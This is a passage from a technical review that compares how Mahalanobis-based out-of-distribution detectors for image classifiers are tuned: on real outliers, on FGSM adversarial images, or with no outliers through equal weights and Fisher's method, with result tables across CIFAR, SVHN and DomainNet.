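Lee and Kang made the same comparison with the full list of class distances, plus one number for the overall size of the features. With linear fits, inflation was 8.33 points on ImageNet and 16.83 on CIFAR-100 when the distances were in class order, and 3.11 and 6.83 when they were sorted. Inflation was higher with the unsorted distances on all 17 networks, although both versions contain the same numbers and have the same number of weights.

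Unlike the penultimate-layer features, the 13 channels also do not reveal which class is nearest. Across all the ImageNet fits, the average cosine was 0.910 for inputs that do not reveal the class and 0.418 for inputs that do. In one comparison with 13 inputs of each kind, the displacement was almost three times as long for the channels as for random combinations of features. The channels still had less inflation because their cosine was 0.891, compared with 0.403 for the random combinations.

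Less inflation doesn't always mean better detection of new outliers. Sorting the distances raised the hold-out AUROC from 76.1% to 80.0% on CIFAR-100 but lowered it from 90.1% to 88.9% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the distances labeled by class contained some information that was useful across datasets, along with much that was not.

### What the results suggest for the 2018 detector

Lee and Kang's combiners use measurements from the penultimate layer and the classifier's output. They tested neither ε nor per-layer weights, so applying their results to the 2018 detector is an inference. Like their set of 13 channels, the detector's layer ensemble has few inputs, one per block, and none of them reveals which class is nearest. This similarity suggests modest inflation, perhaps the 2 to 5 points that Lee and Kang found for the linear combiner with 13 channels.

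In Kamoi and Kobayashi's tests, that estimate is about right for transfers from TinyImageNet or LSUN to SVHN, but far too low for many transfers from SVHN, where the loss reached 55 points. One reason may be that Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned on a single dataset, while the hold-out protocol uses several. When Lee and Kang fitted the sorted distances for CIFAR-100 to one other dataset instead of five, the inflation rose from 6.83 to 10.45 points, which is still too little to explain the worst cases.

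The layer scores also show the depth at which an image looks unusual, which Lee and Kang's inputs mostly do not. Different outliers stand out at different depths, so the pattern of scores across layers can identify a dataset even though no single score indicates the class. Sorting the scores by size would remove this information, but the regression could then no longer give less weight to a bad layer.

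ε is a single number, like the constant that transferred without inflation, which suggests that choosing it on one validation dataset could be reasonable. But Lee and colleagues chose ε on the target dataset, so the closer comparison is with the constant chosen the same way, whose inflation was 0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100. Even this comparison is loose, because ε changes the image itself and a large step can overshoot. ODIN's settings transferred poorly from SVHN, so having only one or two constants to tune does not guarantee good transfer.

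The formula gives another reason to suspect ε. The angle between two datasets is the same in both directions, so if the formula applied, tuning on SVHN and testing on TinyImageNet should preserve the same fraction of the separation as the reverse. If the scores are normally distributed, that fraction is $\Phi^{-1}$ of the AUROC after transfer divided by $\Phi^{-1}$ of the AUROC after tuning on the test dataset. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the fraction calculated from Kamoi and Kobayashi's figures is 0.10 from SVHN to TinyImageNet and 0.62 in the other direction. A difference in ε could explain the asymmetry, because ε changes the layer scores before the regression weights them. Different covariances in the two outlier datasets could also explain it, because the formula assumes the covariances are the same.

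Outlier tuning of ε seems to matter less when comparing the penultimate-layer score alone with other detectors. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, the Mahalanobis detector beat softmax confidence on 14 of 16 pairs of familiar and outlier datasets, both with and without outlier tuning. It beat ODIN on 12 pairs when neither detector was tuned on outliers and on 11 when both were. These counts don't measure how much the detectors' AUROCs changed, but they suggest that the Mahalanobis detector's advantage at this layer doesn't depend on choosing ε with outlier samples.

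### Separate validation outliers in OpenOOD v1.5

*OpenOOD v1.5* addresses this problem by setting aside tuning outliers whose classes do not appear among the test outliers. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, these are 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes. For ImageNet networks, they are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. The benchmark's software can find the detector settings with the best AUROC on the validation images, then use them for the final test on every outlier dataset.

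Each network therefore has a single detector instead of one for each kind of outlier. On the CIFAR networks, the detector is tested on SVHN, handwritten digits, textures and scenes, none of which were used to tune it. The benchmark also leaves out the resized TinyImageNet and LSUN images, whose artifacts made some of the 2018 tests easier.

*OpenOOD v1.5* lists the 2018 paper among those that chose settings using test samples. This is slightly unfair, since Lee and colleagues kept their tuning images separate from the test images.

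The separation is incomplete because the validation images come from the same collections as some of the test images. Lee and Kang note that one of the six outlier datasets for CIFAR-100 and one of the five for ImageNet are therefore tested with settings tuned on images from the same collection. For CIFAR networks, this dataset is TinyImageNet, which is one of the two outlier datasets that resemble the training images and so accounts for half of that group's average score.

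The results may also depend on which dataset the benchmark uses for validation. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's tests, TinyImageNet was a much better choice than SVHN, so a benchmark that tuned on SVHN might rank detectors differently. The method of Shafaei and colleagues avoids relying on one choice but takes much more work. They also advise users to tune on as wide a variety of outliers as possible. Lee and Kang's results support this advice but also show its limits. With unsorted class distances on CIFAR-100, the AUROC on a new dataset was 67.0% after fitting to one other dataset and 76.1% after fitting to five, but the reference score reached 80.8% without any outliers.

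## Tuning on adversarial samples

Lee and colleagues also tuned their detector without any outlier dataset, using in-distribution images and copies of them altered by FGSM, a one-step attack that raises a classifier's loss. On most of their 18 pairs, this worked almost as well as tuning on the test outliers, with a median drop in TNR at 95% TPR of less than one point. On five pairs, the drop was 20 points or more. When Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated the procedure, they got nearly the same AUROCs for most pairs but very different ones for the ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

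### The procedure

Adversarial tuning follows the same steps as outlier tuning but replaces the outliers with FGSM copies of in-distribution images. It therefore selects the ε and layer weights α that best separate the original images from their attacked copies.

The attack's step size is separate from ε. The attack creates the tuning samples, while ε is the size of the step that the finished detector applies to every image it scores.

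Because no outliers enter the procedure, each network has one detector for all three outlier datasets, instead of the three that outlier tuning produces.

### Reasons to expect success or failure

Mondal and colleagues give the usual argument for tuning on adversarial samples. An adversarial change moves an image into a region where training data are sparse, making it less likely under the training distribution, as a real outlier would be. Kamoi and Kobayashi found some support for this in the penultimate layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Both SVHN and FGSM images varied more than familiar images did, even along the directions in which the training data barely vary, which the Mahalanobis score weights most heavily.

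*Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* (2020) found a similar resemblance for a detector that scores each channel of a network separately. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, AUROC varied across channels in much the same way for FGSM images as for four sets of real outliers. Weights fitted to FGSM images should therefore suit the outliers too, at least for that detector.

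An FGSM copy of a cat photograph still shows the cat, but almost every pixel value has moved up or down by the same amount. A picture of a house number has unfamiliar content and lacks this pattern of pixel changes. Because the originals and their FGSM copies have the same content, the regression can learn which layers react to the pattern but little about which layers react to unfamiliar content.

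The tuning task may also be too easy. The detector of Lee and colleagues separated FGSM images from normal ones with an AUROC of at least 99.6% on all six networks. If many settings are almost perfect on the attacked images, tuning does little to identify the ones that work on outliers.

A modified version of the two-layer example shows this. Suppose FGSM lowers the score in both layers by 10 standard deviations, while an outlier dataset lowers only the second layer's score, by 3. A detector that uses only the first layer and one that uses only the second both have an AUROC of practically 100% on the FGSM images. On the outliers, the first detector has an AUROC of 50% and the second 98.3%.

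### Results on the 18 pairs

The table gives TNR at 95% TPR, in percent, from Lee and colleagues' published results. The last column shows ODIN with its temperature and ε chosen on samples of the test outliers.

| Network and training set | Outliers | Mahalanobis, outlier-tuned | Mahalanobis, adversarially tuned | Change | ODIN, outlier-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.8 | 89.6 | −1.2 | 86.2 |
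| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 95.0 | 94.9 | −0.1 | 92.4 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 97.2 | 97.2 | 0.0 | 96.2 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 82.5 | 62.2 | −20.3 | 70.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 86.6 | 87.2 | +0.6 | 42.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 91.4 | 91.4 | 0.0 | 41.2 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 96.8 | 97.5 | +0.7 | 71.7 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | TinyImageNet | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 84.1 |
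| DenseNet, SVHN | LSUN | 100 | 100 | 0.0 | 81.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4 | 75.8 | −20.6 | 86.6 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 97.1 | 95.5 | −1.6 | 72.5 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9 | 98.1 | −0.8 | 73.8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9 | 41.9 | −50.0 | 62.7 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.9 | 70.3 | −20.6 | 49.2 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9 | 56.6 | −34.3 | 45.6 |
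| ResNet, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 94.1 | −4.3 | 79.8 |
| ResNet, SVHN | TinyImageNet | 99.9 | 99.2 | −0.7 | 82.1 |
| ResNet, SVHN | LSUN | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 77.3 |
| Mean | | 94.7 | 86.2 | −8.5 | 72.0 |

The losses are very uneven. The ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 accounts for 68% of the total, and the five pairs that lost at least 20 points account for 95%. The loss on the worst pair is smaller when measured by AUROC, which falls from 98.4% to 84.4%.

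SVHN was the hardest outlier dataset for adversarial tuning. The four networks trained on CIFAR images lost an average of 23.0 points on SVHN and 7.1 points on TinyImageNet and LSUN. The smaller loss is weaker evidence that the method works, because those two datasets contain resizing artifacts. The networks trained on SVHN lost only 0.7 points on average, but almost any settings work for them.

### Two claims about the results

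Lee and colleagues write that the detector can be tuned with in-distribution samples alone "while maintaining its performance". This is true of ten of the 18 pairs, which lost less than one point or gained slightly. It is roughly true of three more, which lost between 1 and 5 points, and clearly false of the other five. A user with only a trained network and its data could not tell from the 2018 results which group their own case would fall into, because the ResNet and the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 behaved so differently on TinyImageNet and LSUN.

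They also write that the adversarially tuned detector "even outperforms ODIN validated with OOD", meaning ODIN tuned on outlier samples. This is true of the averages and of 15 individual pairs. The three exceptions all have SVHN as outliers:

- DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100: 62.2% against 70.6% for ODIN
- ResNet trained on CIFAR-10: 75.8% against 86.6%
- ResNet trained on CIFAR-100: 41.9% against 62.7%

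SVHN is the outlier dataset for only four networks, so the claim fails on three of the four. By AUROC, it also fails for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with LSUN as outliers, where ODIN leads 85.6% to 82.3%.

When both detectors were tuned on adversarial samples, the Mahalanobis detector had a higher TNR than ODIN for every pair of network and outlier dataset, by between 4 and 49 points. It also had a higher AUROC for every pair, though by only 0.4 points in the closest case. For the DenseNet trained on SVHN, ODIN's results were identical to those of softmax confidence on all three outlier datasets. Its tuning presumably chose a temperature of 1 and an ε of zero, which make ODIN the same as softmax confidence.

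The adversarially tuned Mahalanobis detector does less well on another measure that Lee and colleagues report, the area under the precision-recall curve with familiar images as positives. This area is larger when fewer of the images a detector accepts are outliers. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with LSUN as outliers, the detector's area was 70.3%, compared with 82.1% for ODIN and 77.6% for softmax confidence. It also ranked last with TinyImageNet as outliers. On both pairs, therefore, its highest-scoring images included more outliers than those of the other two methods.

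### CIFAR-10 against SVHN with three kinds of tuning

For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as outliers, the 2018 results also include the bare Mahalanobis score, so readers can compare no tuning, tuning on adversarial samples and tuning on outliers. Softmax confidence is the untuned counterpart of ODIN.

| Detector and measure (%) | Nothing tuned | Tuned on FGSM images | Tuned on SVHN images |
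|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, TNR at 95% TPR | 54.5 | 75.8 | 96.4 |
| Mahalanobis, AUROC | 93.9 | 95.5 | 99.1 |
| ODIN, TNR at 95% TPR | 32.5 | 40.3 | 86.6 |
| ODIN, AUROC | 89.9 | 86.5 | 96.7 |

Input perturbation and the layer ensemble together raised the Mahalanobis detector's TNR by 42 points when tuned on SVHN, but by only 21 points when tuned on FGSM images. About half of the TNR gain and about 70% of the AUROC gain depended on having SVHN samples. ODIN depended on them even more. Without them, its TNR gain fell from 54 points to 8, and its AUROC fell below that of softmax confidence.

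For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues do not report the score with both additions left out, so it is unclear whether its TNR of 41.9% on SVHN is better or worse than that score.

### A replication with different failures

Kamoi and Kobayashi also tried FGSM tuning on the same 18 pairs. When they tuned the detector on the test outliers, their AUROCs were within 0.2 points of the 2018 figures on every pair. With FGSM tuning, they were within 0.3 points of the 2018 figures on 11 pairs. The table shows the AUROCs, in percent, for the other seven.

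| Network and training set | Outliers | FGSM-tuned, Lee and colleagues | FGSM-tuned, Kamoi and Kobayashi | Outlier-tuned, Kamoi and Kobayashi | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.8 | 89.5 | 97.1 | 82.7 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.5 | 67.5 | 99.1 | 89.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 99.0 | 94.9 | 99.5 | 91.0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 99.5 | 98.0 | 99.7 | 91.0 |
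| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 84.4 | 93.2 | 98.4 | 79.5 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 87.9 | 76.3 | 98.2 | 77.2 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 82.3 | 65.4 | 98.2 | 75.8 |

The largest disagreement is on the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as outliers. In the 2018 results, FGSM tuning improved on the bare score. In the replication, it made the detector far worse than the bare score, which has an AUROC of 93.9%. The pair with the largest loss of TNR in 2018, CIFAR-100 against SVHN on the ResNet, did almost 9 points better in the replication. FGSM tuning is unreliable on these ResNets in both papers, but it fails on different dataset pairs.

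The results match closely under outlier tuning, which suggests that the disagreement comes from the FGSM tuning itself. The choice of familiar samples may be one source. Kamoi and Kobayashi reused detectors fitted to recognize attacks, and that fitting also treated images with random noise as familiar. Lee and colleagues included such images in their attack experiments, but they mention only in-distribution and FGSM images when they describe tuning for outliers.

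Another result in the replication suggests that FGSM tuning is sensitive to small changes in the detector. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tested a simpler score, the Mahalanobis distance to a single mean for all the training data, computed without class labels. Under outlier tuning, this score came within a point of the original on SVHN for both the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 ResNets. Under FGSM tuning, it was 21 points better than the original for the CIFAR-10 ResNet and 15 points worse for the CIFAR-100 ResNet.

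Tuning on FGSM images often worked better than tuning on real outliers from a different dataset than the test outliers. For the four CIFAR networks tested on TinyImageNet and LSUN, FGSM tuning beat SVHN tuning in all eight cases, for example by 97.3% to 71.9% for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet tested on TinyImageNet. But when SVHN supplied the test outliers, tuning on TinyImageNet or LSUN beat FGSM tuning for three of the four networks.

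Adding ODIN's score to the regression had helped when the tuning outliers were SVHN images, but it was risky when they were FGSM images. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it then lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 67.5% to 38.2%. Kamoi and Kobayashi explain that ODIN relies on the softmax output, which the attack manipulates directly. Confidence under attack is therefore a poor guide to confidence on real outliers.

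### A comparison with Gram matrices

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, state that both the Mahalanobis detector and ODIN perform worse when tuned on FGSM images instead of real outliers. They give no figures for this, so their paper does not settle the disagreement between the other two papers. Their tables compare their own detector, which needs no outliers, with the outlier-tuned versions.

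The Gram matrix detector computes each entry of a layer's matrix by multiplying the outputs of two channels and summing over positions. For each class, it records the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images. A new image's deviation is the total amount by which its entries fall outside the range for its predicted class. To combine layers, the detector divides each layer's deviation by its average on familiar images and adds the results, so it has no weights to fit to outliers or attacks.

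Sastry and Oore used the networks that Lee and colleagues had released, so the two sets of results can be compared. Over the 18 pairs, the Gram detector has a mean TNR of 94.9%, about the same as the outlier-tuned Mahalanobis detector and 9 points above the adversarially tuned one. On the five pairs where adversarial tuning lost the most, it leads the adversarially tuned detector by 22 to 40 points:

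| Network and training set | Outliers | Mahalanobis, adversarially tuned | Gram matrices | Mahalanobis, outlier-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 62.2 | 89.3 | 82.5 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 75.8 | 97.6 | 96.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 41.9 | 80.8 | 91.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 70.3 | 94.8 | 90.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 56.6 | 96.6 | 90.9 |

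These outliers are therefore detectable without any samples of them, and the large losses come from the adversarially tuned detector rather than the networks. However, the Gram detector is 17 points behind the adversarially tuned Mahalanobis detector at detecting CIFAR-10 images with a DenseNet trained on SVHN. Sastry and Oore also report that it does poorly on outliers that resemble the training data, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 network.

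### Possible causes of the losses

The most natural explanation is that the layer weights learn to recognize FGSM's noise pattern, though results on other attacks offer mixed evidence. Lee and colleagues tuned the detector on FGSM images and tested it on three other attacks. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC was at most 3.3 points lower than with tuning on the attack being tested, while the loss on outliers was 10 to 16 points. For this network, the FGSM-tuned settings seem to suit attacks better than outliers. But across all six networks the average loss was about 3 points for both, and the ResNet trained on SVHN lost 23.5 points on DeepFool and almost nothing on outliers.

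Mondal and colleagues suggest that detectors with many settings overfit to adversarial changes. They tuned five newer detectors on FGSM images and, for comparison, on classes held out from training. On ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, the three detectors with a single setting did about as well or up to one point better when tuned on FGSM images. A detector with three settings did 0.8 points worse with FGSM, and one with seven did 6.7 points worse. In their other tests, the seven-setting detector's gap was only 1 to 3 points. This fits their explanation, but the detectors also differ in other ways, and the Mahalanobis detector was not among them.

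A poor choice of ε could also explain some of the losses. Since perturbation helps on SVHN but can hurt on TinyImageNet and LSUN, too small an ε would hurt detection mainly on SVHN. That matches the 2018 losses for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. Too small an ε does not explain the AUROC of 67.5% in the replication, because even leaving out the perturbation should not make the detector worse than the bare score. An AUROC that low would require bad layer weights or too large an ε.

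None of these papers tests the two causes separately. One could do so by fitting the weights on FGSM images and choosing ε on outliers, then doing the reverse.

The strength of the attack may also matter. In the 2018 experiments, the largest change to any pixel value in CIFAR images was three to seven times as large with FGSM as with the attack by Carlini and Wagner. *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* tried five strengths and kept the one that gave the best detection on held-out adversarial images. Mondal and colleagues chose among three in a similar way. Choosing the strength this way avoids using outliers, but it favors strong attacks that are easy to detect, and a weaker attack might be a better stand-in for outliers that are hard to tell from the training data.

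## Tuning with in-distribution data alone

A user who has no outliers can choose ε and α from familiar images alone, or leave out input perturbation, layer weighting or both. Hsu and colleagues tuned the 2018 detector this way, picking the ε that raised the scores of familiar images the most and giving every layer the same weight. For DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10, the share of outliers rejected at 95% TPR was at most 5.5 percentage points lower than in the outlier-tuned results of Lee and colleagues. For DenseNets trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN as outliers, the share fell from 82.5% to 43.3%. Converting the layer scores to p-values recovers part of this loss, but SVHN detection remains weak.

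### Choosing ε from familiar images

Hsu and colleagues hold out some familiar images, perturb them with each of six values of ε, and keep the value that gives the highest average score:

$$\varepsilon^*=\arg\max_{\varepsilon\in E}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}M\bigl(\hat x_i(\varepsilon)\bigr),\qquad E=\{0.0025,\,0.005,\,0.01,\,0.02,\,0.04,\,0.08\}.$$

Here $\hat x_i(\varepsilon)$ is the $i$-th held-out image after a step of size ε, and $M$ is the detector's total score. Because a long step can overshoot, the rule selects the step size that brings familiar images closest to their class means. Each network uses a single ε for all outliers. The search requires no class labels and does not measure detection performance, so it cannot fit ε to a benchmark. However, the list of candidate step sizes does not include zero, so the rule cannot turn the step off for a network where it hurts detection.

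The rule relies on ODIN's assumption that perturbation raises the scores of in-distribution inputs more than those of outliers. It does not test this assumption, because it averages scores over in-distribution inputs only and its result is the same however much outlier scores rise.

An example shows how this can go wrong. As in the earlier examples with slopes, we assume each distance falls at a constant rate until the image reaches the class mean and then grows at the same rate.

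| Image | Starting distance | Slope | Score at ε = 0 | Score at ε = 0.02 | Score at ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 | 50 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Outlier with a moderate slope | 3 | 75 | −9 | −2.25 | 0 |
| Outlier with a steep slope | 3 | 200 | −9 | −1 | −25 |

If all familiar images were like the one in the table, the rule would choose ε = 0.04, which moves them exactly to the class mean. It also moves the outlier with the moderate slope there, so the detector can no longer separate the two. Halving ε, the remedy for overshooting in a coarse search, restores the difference. The steep outlier is easy to reject at ε = 0.04, where it has gone far past the class mean, but at ε = 0.02 its score equals that of the familiar image.

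The steep outlier behaves like the SVHN images that Kamoi and Kobayashi studied, whose features moved farther than those of CIFAR-10 images. A step that suits familiar images may therefore be too long for outliers, so the rule could work for the Mahalanobis score even though it rests on a wrong assumption. In that case, halving the step would be risky. But Hsu and colleagues report that halving it maintained or improved detection for all the scores they tried, including the Mahalanobis score.

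### Combining layers without fitted weights

The simplest replacement for fitted weights is to set every α to 1. This has some justification in the Gaussian model, where each layer's score is twice a log density, up to a constant. Log densities of independent features add, so if the layers were independent, the plain sum would measure how improbable all the features are together. Layers in a real network are not independent, so an oddity that persists through ten layers counts about ten times. Wide layers also dominate the sum.

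*No True State-of-the-Art?* uses only the penultimate layer, on the grounds that nobody can choose the layer weights properly without outliers. This avoids the scale problem but gives up whatever the earlier layers could detect.

A third approach puts the layers on a common scale before combining them. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, convert each layer's result to a p-value, the probability that a familiar image would look at least as unusual. With $n$ familiar images for comparison, the p-value of a low Mahalanobis score at layer $\ell$ is

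$$p_\ell(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: M_\ell(x_i)\le M_\ell(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

Adding 1 to the count keeps the p-value above zero. For example, if 49 of 999 familiar images score as low as the new image, the p-value is 50/1,000, or 5%. A p-value of 5% means the same in a layer with 512 features as in one with 64, so the two layers now have equal influence.

Haroush and colleagues combine the $L$ layers by Fisher's method, a standard way to pool evidence from several statistical tests:

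$$T(x)=-2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ln p_\ell(x).$$

A larger $T$ is stronger evidence that the image is an outlier. For two independent layers, the probability that a familiar image has a $T$ at least this large is $p_1p_2\,(1-\ln(p_1p_2))$, which is the combined p-value. An image with p-values of 1% and 50% gets a combined p-value of 3.1%, so a detector that rejects below 5% would reject it even though one layer looks ordinary. An image with p-values of 10% at both layers gets 5.6% and passes.

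This formula fails when the layers depend on each other. If two layers always had the same p-value, the formula would count the same evidence twice. It would reject every familiar image with a p-value below 9.3%, so the false alarm rate would be 9.3% instead of 5%. Haroush and colleagues avoid this by measuring the distribution of $T$ on familiar images, using held-out images when they want a guaranteed false alarm rate. Correlated layers still make $T$ more variable and outliers harder to distinguish. The correlation faded quickly with distance between layers in the ResNets but extended even to distant layers in the DenseNets.

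The guarantee also depends on which class provides the comparison images. If the detector compares an image only with the class the network predicts, a misclassified in-distribution image may look unusual for that class. At a nominal 5% level and 80% classification accuracy, the proven limit on the false-alarm rate is 24%. Testing the image against every class and keeping the largest p-value restores the 5% limit, regardless of accuracy.

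### The two-layer example without tuning

The two-layer example with independent scores shows the trade-offs of each approach. Set A again lowers only the first layer's score and set B only the second layer's, each by 3. A new set C lowers both scores by 2. The table gives the share of each set that a detector rejects when it accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Rule | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
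| First layer only | 91% | 5% | 64% |
| Second layer only | 5% | 91% | 64% |
| Equal weights | 68% | 68% | 88% |
| Fisher's method | 83% | 83% | 86% |
| A separate threshold for each layer | 86% | 86% | 77% |

With separate thresholds, the detector rejects an image if either score is too low. Each threshold has to accept about 97.5% of familiar images so that the two together still accept 95%. Separate thresholds work best when an image looks unusual in only one layer, and equal weights work best when it looks unusual in both. Fisher's method is close to the best in each case. A regression fitted to set A uses only the first layer and achieves 91% on A but only 5% on B. None of these three rules matches its result on A, but none has a weakness as severe as its result on B.

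Anthony and Kamnitsas also keep separate detectors at several depths of the network, because summing their scores could hide evidence from one depth. Each detector needs a stricter threshold for rejecting images as more detectors are added. With four detectors, each must accept 98.75% of familiar images to guarantee that all four together accept at least 95%.

### Results on the 2018 outliers

The next table compares two untuned combinations with the outlier-tuned results of Lee and colleagues. The equal-weight combination uses an ε chosen by the rule for familiar images, and Fisher's method uses no perturbation. The figures are TNR at 95% TPR, in percent.

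| Network and training set | Outliers | Outlier-tuned, Lee and colleagues | Equal weights and chosen ε, Hsu and colleagues | Fisher's method, Haroush and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.8 | 90.6 | 90.1 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 95.0 | 90.9 | 94.7 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 97.2 | 91.7 | 97.3 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 82.5 | 43.3 | 65.8 |
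| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 86.6 | 82.0 | 89.8 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 91.4 | 82.6 | 93.3 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4 | 46.2 | 67.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 97.1 | 85.1 | 92.7 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9 | 87.4 | 95.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9 | 25.7 | 22.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.9 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9 | 81.8 | 90.1 |
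| Mean | | 92.5 | 74.2 | 82.3 |

On TinyImageNet and LSUN, whose resizing artifacts make them easy to detect, Fisher's method comes within one point of outlier tuning on average, and equal weights come within eight points. The gaps are much larger on SVHN, where the average is 90.4% with outlier tuning, 61.6% with Fisher's method and 51.5% with equal weights. Only the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 does about equally well with all three.

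Haroush and colleagues used the networks that Lee and colleagues had released, so the two papers' results for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 can be compared to find the source of the drop in SVHN detection. With no perturbation, the penultimate layer alone rejected 54.5% of SVHN images, Fisher's method 67.4% and the layer ensemble with fitted weights 91.5%. Fisher's method used more layers than the fitted ensemble, so it is unlikely to have done worse for lack of layers. Most of the benefit of the extra layers apparently came from knowing which ones SVHN disturbs.

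Haroush and colleagues report that Fisher's method averages 86.7% over all 18 pairs, 2.8 points more than the 83.9% they give for the Mahalanobis detector without outlier tuning. But in their main comparison, the adversarially tuned detector averages 86.1%, which agrees with the 2018 results and reduces the improvement to 0.6 points. The method's practical advantage is that it needs no adversarial samples or extra passes through the network.

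They raised the average to 88.2% by using a random quarter of the channels in each layer. This was the sampling rate that worked best, so the figure reflects some tuning on the results. They also tried a separate covariance matrix for each class, but on the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, this version rejected none of the outliers. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, too few for an invertible covariance matrix of 512 features.

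Haroush and colleagues' best detector replaces the Mahalanobis distance with a p-value for each channel, computed from the channel's largest value instead of its average. It combines the channels by Simes's test, which is sensitive to a few extreme values, and the layers by Fisher's method. It rejected 96.4% of outliers on average, more than the outlier-tuned Mahalanobis detector. However, they picked this design from eight alternatives by comparing average rejection rates, which ranged from 80.1% to 96.4%, on the same 18 pairs. Choosing a design this way also uses the test outliers, though less directly than fitting weights to each dataset.

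### How much the networks matter

Hsu and colleagues trained their own DenseNets and ResNets for the equal-weight results, but copied the outlier-tuned results from the 2018 paper. Some of each difference in the table may therefore come from the networks rather than the tuning.

They trained each network three times, which gives a sense of the random variation. For the Mahalanobis detector on DenseNets, the standard deviation of TNR on these three outlier datasets was 0.3 to 1.7 points with CIFAR-10 and 1.6 to 2.7 points with CIFAR-100. The loss of 0.2 points on SVHN with CIFAR-10 is therefore within random variation, while the loss of 39 points with CIFAR-100 is far too large to be chance. ODIN varied much more on the same networks. With CIFAR-10, its standard deviations were 16 to 18 points on TinyImageNet and LSUN.

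Repeated training with one recipe does not show how much results vary between recipes, and the ODIN results suggest that they can vary a lot. For DenseNets trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN without outlier tuning rejected 59.4% of TinyImageNet images and 64.0% of LSUN images in the newer experiments. The 2018 figures, with outlier tuning, were only 42.6% and 41.2%. Access to outliers should not make ODIN so much worse, so most of the gap is probably due to differences between the networks.

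A comparison of untuned detectors supports the same conclusion. *No True State-of-the-Art?* reports that the penultimate-layer score on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 75.3% with CIFAR-10 images as outliers and 83.7% with TinyImageNet. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the single-layer detector on a ResNet-18 averaged 58.7% over CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The benchmark uses TinyImageNet images without the resizing artifacts, but this explains only part of the gap. Even if the detector did no better than chance (50%) on those images, its average would imply an AUROC of about 67% on CIFAR-10, well below 75.3%.

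The largest SVHN losses probably still come from the missing outlier samples, since there are also large losses with Fisher's method on the original networks. The cause of the 4 to 12 point differences between outlier tuning and equal weights on TinyImageNet and LSUN is harder to identify.

### New classes and new styles

Hsu and colleagues also tested the detector on DomainNet, a collection of larger images in several styles. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs from 173 of its 345 classes. The outliers differed from these photographs in content (e.g. photographs from the other classes), in style (e.g. sketches of the familiar classes), or in both. The table shows AUROC, in percent, for the Mahalanobis detector with equal weights and for softmax confidence.

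| Outliers | Mahalanobis | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | 53.6 | 75.1 |
| Sketches, familiar classes | 59.5 | 75.5 |
| Sketches, new classes | 60.4 | 81.8 |
| Infographics, familiar classes | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Infographics, new classes | 80.9 | 82.1 |
| Quick drawings, familiar classes | 67.4 | 78.8 |
| Quick drawings, new classes | 66.1 | 80.5 |
| Uniform random noise | 99.8 | 54.7 |
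| Gaussian random noise | 99.9 | 71.3 |

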